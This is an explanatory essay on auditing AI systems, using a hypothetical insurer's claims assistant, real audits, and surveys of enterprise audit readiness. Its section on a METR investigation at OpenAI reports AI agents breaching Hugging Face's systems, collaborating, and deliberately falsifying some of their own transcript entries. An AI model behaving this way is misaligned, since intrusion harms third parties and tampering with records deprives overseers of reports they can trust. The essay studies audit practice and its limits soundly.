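Version pinning means requesting a dated or otherwise fixed version of a model instead of a name that the vendor can reassign to a newer version. Pinning keeps a planned upgrade from reaching customers overnight and gives the insurer time to run its fixed claims through both the old and new versions and examine every recommendation that differs.

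Even when the insurer pins a model version, the servers can change, as Anthropic's 2025 faults showed, and the vendor can retire that version. The insurer's prompt, its documents, and its customers' claims can change too. Pinning can also keep a known fault in place, so the insurer needs a way to approve urgent corrections quickly.

Change notices help only if they leave enough time for a new audit. If the vendor gives two weeks' notice and the audit takes six, the insurer must either run an unaudited model for four weeks or stop using the assistant. The insurer should therefore negotiate a contractual notice period longer than its audit takes. Facchini found that providers usually state notice periods in documentation they can edit, and that providers gave less notice than promised in both cases the study could check.

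The contract should also require the vendor to report faults promptly once it discovers them, giving the dates, the affected versions and, if the vendor can identify them, the insurer's own affected requests. With a list of those requests, the insurer could reopen the right claims. If the vendor reported only that a fault affected 0.8% of all requests, the insurer might have about 80 affected cases a month but could not identify them.

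## What real audits and surveys of auditors show

Few audits of working AI systems are public, because the report usually belongs to the company that paid for it. Public examples include a university trial, a government pilot, a city's compulsory audits of hiring systems and an investigation after a serious incident. What the auditors could conclude depended heavily on what the company let them see and which questions both sides had agreed on. Surveys cover far more companies, but they mostly record what people believe about their own organisations.

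### A university trial on two working systems

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a procedure for outside assurance professionals and tried it on two real systems. One tags business documents for a large private company, and the other helps a government agency allocate housing assistance.

The assessor starts with a matrix of who should be responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, then interviews those people, from the organisation's leaders and developers to the system's users and the communities it affects. The assessor next examines the data, models and test results, scores both the process and its outcomes against a rubric of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations.

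At our insurer, the matrix might make the claims manager responsible for approving changes to the system prompt. The manager tells the assessor that the engineers approve them, and the engineers say that the manager does. Nobody has approved a change for a year. An auditor could resubmit thousands of claims without discovering this.

The trials revealed problems specific to each system. Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts with practical experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance, and reported early evidence that the procedure is sound and usable. They concluded that assessors need to be able to adapt it, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

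The same team designed the procedure and ran both trials, so nobody yet knows whether a different assessor would find the same problems. The six experts were independent, but they judged how the procedure would probably work rather than running it. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies, and they do not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes. A high score would therefore be a good reason to think that the insurer manages its assistant carefully, but only indirect evidence about how the assistant treats two identical claims.

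### Singapore's pilot with 17 companies

In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined whole applications rather than the underlying models, and our insurer needs the same kind of testing.

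The organisers concluded that testers should first work out which risks matter for the particular use. Testers should also expect to build their own test data, because suitable data seldom exists. They should check the steps inside the application as well as the final output. For the claims assistant, they would check which clauses the search retrieved before checking the recommendation. The organisers also concluded that testers should use language models as judges only with care.

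The organisations volunteered for the pilot, and its purpose was to learn how to test, not to certify anyone. It therefore gives no pass rate that a buyer could apply to other products. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and also covers agents and risks such as data leaks.

### New York City's compulsory hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor's main calculation is:

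impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 200 of 500 men (40%) and 180 of 500 women (36%), the ratio for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 0.90. The auditor can calculate this from records of past candidates without running the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.50 would also meet the audit requirement, although the employer might face liability under discrimination law.

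Like other averages, the ratio doesn't show changes that cancel out. If a second run rejected 60 of the women the tool had advanced and advanced 60 other women instead, the ratio would still be 0.90. An employer that has never used the tool can also rely on an audit based on other employers' candidates, who may differ from its own.

Early compliance looked very low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices the law requires for candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it did not apply, or uses no such tool.

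Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the same law. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Enforcement was still lagging in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's efforts. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The two teams differed this much even though they were checking something much simpler than a model's behaviour.

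### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, only one external investigation followed. California's law on frontier AI defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so it did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

The investigators' own account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

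| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with the agents' raw reasoning | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyse the transcripts | The main model involved in the breach |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A mandate to assess OpenAI's own investigation |
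| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | The final say on publishing non-public information |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six closely matched questions METR had proposed earlier for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

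The agreement left out much of what a customer would want to know. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the planned remedies were adequate. They also did not ask how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that related events happened before and after.

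METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators had to work from records and could not repeat runs or alter inputs, as an auditor normally would to test an explanation.

The investigators checked fairly carefully whether those records were complete. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit and a second one, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out this set's limitations, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. Some of these were also in the first set. The investigators then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each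 one to a transcript. They estimate that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

A sample of 100 messages is barely large enough to support that figure. Even if all 100 had been traceable, the 95% upper limit on the share of untraceable messages would be about 3%. Checking a sample was still much better than accepting the company's word.

More than 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no sign of subtler tampering, though they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no trace. Besides the usual worry that a company's staff will alter a log, auditors of capable agents have to ask whether the system under audit could write to its own record.

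The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. METR expects that other errors remain undetected. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's model, and some of the runs under investigation were its own. This did not necessarily bias the results, but a second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

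OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers can't otherwise tell whether a deletion was harmless. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

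The report gives preliminary answers to all seven questions. It can support a statement such as "agents collaborated during this incident", which the investigators checked against the agents' own messages and reasoning. Nobody asked the investigators to check whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, so the report isn't evidence that it has.

### Who pays the auditor, and who lets them in

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

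That unusually frank admission applies to almost every voluntary audit. An auditor who must be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even without a fee. The insurer's auditor has two reasons, because the insurer pays the fee and can choose someone else next year.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the company they audit. They recommend standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between audit work and the industry. They also call for an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

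Audit terms vary even for the same auditor. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. The companies could approve which of that evidence became public but had no editorial control. A company can also decline testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted its then latest model to a British government institute for testing.

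Auditors with closer access can be less independent. Goyal and colleagues compare a small group of evaluators embedded in companies with a larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. Their experiments suggest the right choice depends on the audit task, since extra access helped much more with detecting lies than with measuring fairness.

### What the four AI Assurance Levels mean

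Readers need a way to tell a deep audit from a shallow one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which depend on both how much access the auditor has and how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status when proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | API access for weeks or a few months, with some extras | Limited assurance, mainly about one system; relies heavily on what the company provides | The peak of current practice; recommended starting point |
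| 2 | Months of work, partial access to internals, more non-public information | Reasonable assurance that also covers risks across the company; relies less on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Full white-box access | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | At least as deep as level 3 | No materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

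At every level below the top one (levels 1 to 3), a company can still deliberately deceive an auditor who does everything correctly. Financial auditors face a similar limit, but they have had more than a century of fraud cases to learn from.

The OpenAI investigation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The raw reasoning and staff conversations went beyond what level 1 normally involves, but six days on site and no access to the main model fell short of it. No published audit appears to have been given one of the four levels yet, although METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessments since the proposal, in February to March and August to October 2026.

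The levels only partly fit ordinary companies. The paper covers risks such as cyberattacks by users and model theft. Unintended behaviour, which includes unreliable performance, is the closest of the paper's four risk categories to a claims department's concerns.

A single access level would also mislead readers about the audit of our insurer. The auditor could have complete access to the prompts, documents, logs and staff, but only API access to the model. Level 1 would understate the evidence about records, while level 2 would overstate the evidence about the model. The auditor would do better to state the access to each part of the system separately.

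Two of the paper's other proposals would suit any company. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company prefers. They should also make each finding expire when an assumption behind it fails, as the insurer's expiry triggers would.

### Where "only 27% actually are" comes from

According to a July 2026 press release, 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit but "only 27% actually are". The trade press repeated the claim, for example in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026). The wording gives the impression that someone audited these companies and most failed.

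In a survey released by Schellman (2026), a firm that sells compliance audits, 74% of respondents believed that their organisation could already pass an AI compliance audit, and 27% described their AI governance programme as fully mature. Nobody audited the organisations to check these answers. The research company Researchscape surveyed 525 people in the United States between 13 April and 11 May 2026. They worked in AI governance or related roles at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in annual revenue.

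The two questions measure different things, because a company can meet a standard's requirements while it is still improving its programme. An honest respondent could therefore answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) describes the finding more carefully than the headline does, as a gap between confidence and maturity.

Other answers in the survey are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, and 44% said it had procedures for AI incidents. An auditor would probably ask for both documents early on. Since 74% expected to pass and 43% did not report a policy, at least 17% (74 + 43 − 100) expected to pass without reporting one. By the same calculation, at least 30% expected to pass without reporting any AI incident procedures.

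A random sample of 525 would give the 74% figure a margin of error of about four percentage points. That margin doesn't account for differences between people who answer such surveys and people who don't, and Schellman did not weight the results to match any wider group of companies.

Schellman, the survey's sponsor, has a commercial interest in the gap because it sells audits and certification that address it. It was the first body accredited in the United States to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. The data may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to read the survey questions before the headline.

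In Schellman's survey, 78% of organisations with mature governance had AI agents in production, compared with 22% of those still developing their programmes. Schellman treats this as evidence that governance helps companies move faster. But larger budgets could explain both the mature governance and the use of agents, or companies may strengthen their governance after they deploy agents.

### How the question changes the answer

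A survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton appears to show the opposite. According to the Journal of Accountancy, 78% of the businesses surveyed were not strongly confident that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance in the next 90 days. That leaves 22% who were, compared with the 74% in Schellman's survey who thought they could pass.

The surveys' results may be compatible. Someone who thinks their company would probably pass counts as a yes in Schellman's survey but as lacking strong confidence in Grant Thornton's. The word "independent" also suggests a tougher examiner. A consultant could quote the 74% to show that companies are complacent or the 78% to show that they are worried.

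Even a question about a document gets very different answers:

| Survey | Who answered | Share with a formal AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| EY, 2026 | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 98% |
| Schellman, 2026 | 525 people in AI governance and related roles at larger US companies | 57% |
| ISACA, 2026 | Over 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, security and related work | 38% |

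The EY figures come from the *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), and the last row comes from a poll by ISACA, a professional association. Very large companies are more likely to have a written policy, which probably explains part of the spread. Executives may also count a document that more junior employees have never seen. None of the three organisations collected and read the policies.

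The policy question also doesn't measure whether anyone follows the policy. In the EY survey, 47% admitted that their organisation had at some point bypassed its governance to meet a deadline. EY (2026) concluded in September that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. In the ISACA poll, 36% said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions in their organisation. If our insurer's staff didn't know either, the auditor would learn more from watching a reviewer for a day than from reading the written procedure.

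Among organisations in the EY survey that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% said the reviews had uncovered problems, and Neely adds that the reviews went on to change deployment decisions. For a company deciding whether to pay for an audit, the 92% figure is the most useful survey result. It is still self-reported, and a "problem" could be a missing signature. But people have less reason to exaggerate the faults in their own systems than their readiness, so it deserves more weight than the confidence figures.

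### How many internal auditors examine AI

Internal auditors are a company's own staff and see far more than most outsiders. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (November 2026) reported that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their work. The article's summary doesn't describe the sample, identify the sponsor or give the question wording, so the figure could cover anything from a thorough test of a claims system to one line about AI in the annual risk plan.

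The 90% in the headline is the share of audit teams that use AI, perhaps to summarise documents. Those teams may never have tested any of their company's own AI systems. Gartner (2026) got a similar result, 93%, when it polled 161 chief audit executives at a webinar in May 2026, though people who attended may be keener on the subject than their colleagues. In the same poll, 60% of the audit functions had no formal AI strategy.

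Only 28% of leaders in a survey published by Optro, a software vendor, were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. The 77% comes from a different survey, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless, but both could easily be true. Many teams may be assessing AI without much confidence in their methods.

Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal audit often finds the errors, but only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. At the insurer, auditors would find the outdated policy wording only after the refusal letters had gone out.

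### What a buyer can take from an audit report

Suppose a bank that sells the insurer's policies asks for evidence that the claims assistant is reliable. The insurer could send several kinds of report, and the bank could easily read too much into each of them.

| What the auditor did | What the report supports | What the bank might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed staff about who approves prompt changes | Whether the insurer manages changes as it claims | The assistant's answers are stable |
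| Checked documents and logs against a list of requirements | Which required records exist and which are missing | The insurer can reconstruct every past decision |
| Compared last year's refusal rates for two groups | How far apart the rates were in that data | The assistant treats similar customers alike |
| Resubmitted 300 random claims and saw no changes | Fewer than about 1% of such claims would change, in that configuration | The model is internally consistent |
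| Investigated one incident | What happened, within the agreed dates and questions | The insurer has fixed the cause |

The bank could make these mistakes even if the insurer misled no one. The word "audited" on the first page applies to all five reports, and the limits are usually in a scope section that few buyers read. A certificate makes this worse because it may be a single page that lists a standard and a date.

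To protect itself, the bank should ask for the full report rather than the certificate, and check that the scope names the claims assistant and not just the insurer's "AI management system". It should ask which configuration the auditor tested, how the auditor chose the cases, and who could remove material before publication. It should also ask to see the exceptions, which are the places where the auditor found that the criteria weren't met. If the insurer can't share them, the next best thing would be a signed statement from the auditor that nothing important is missing, like the one in the OpenAI report.
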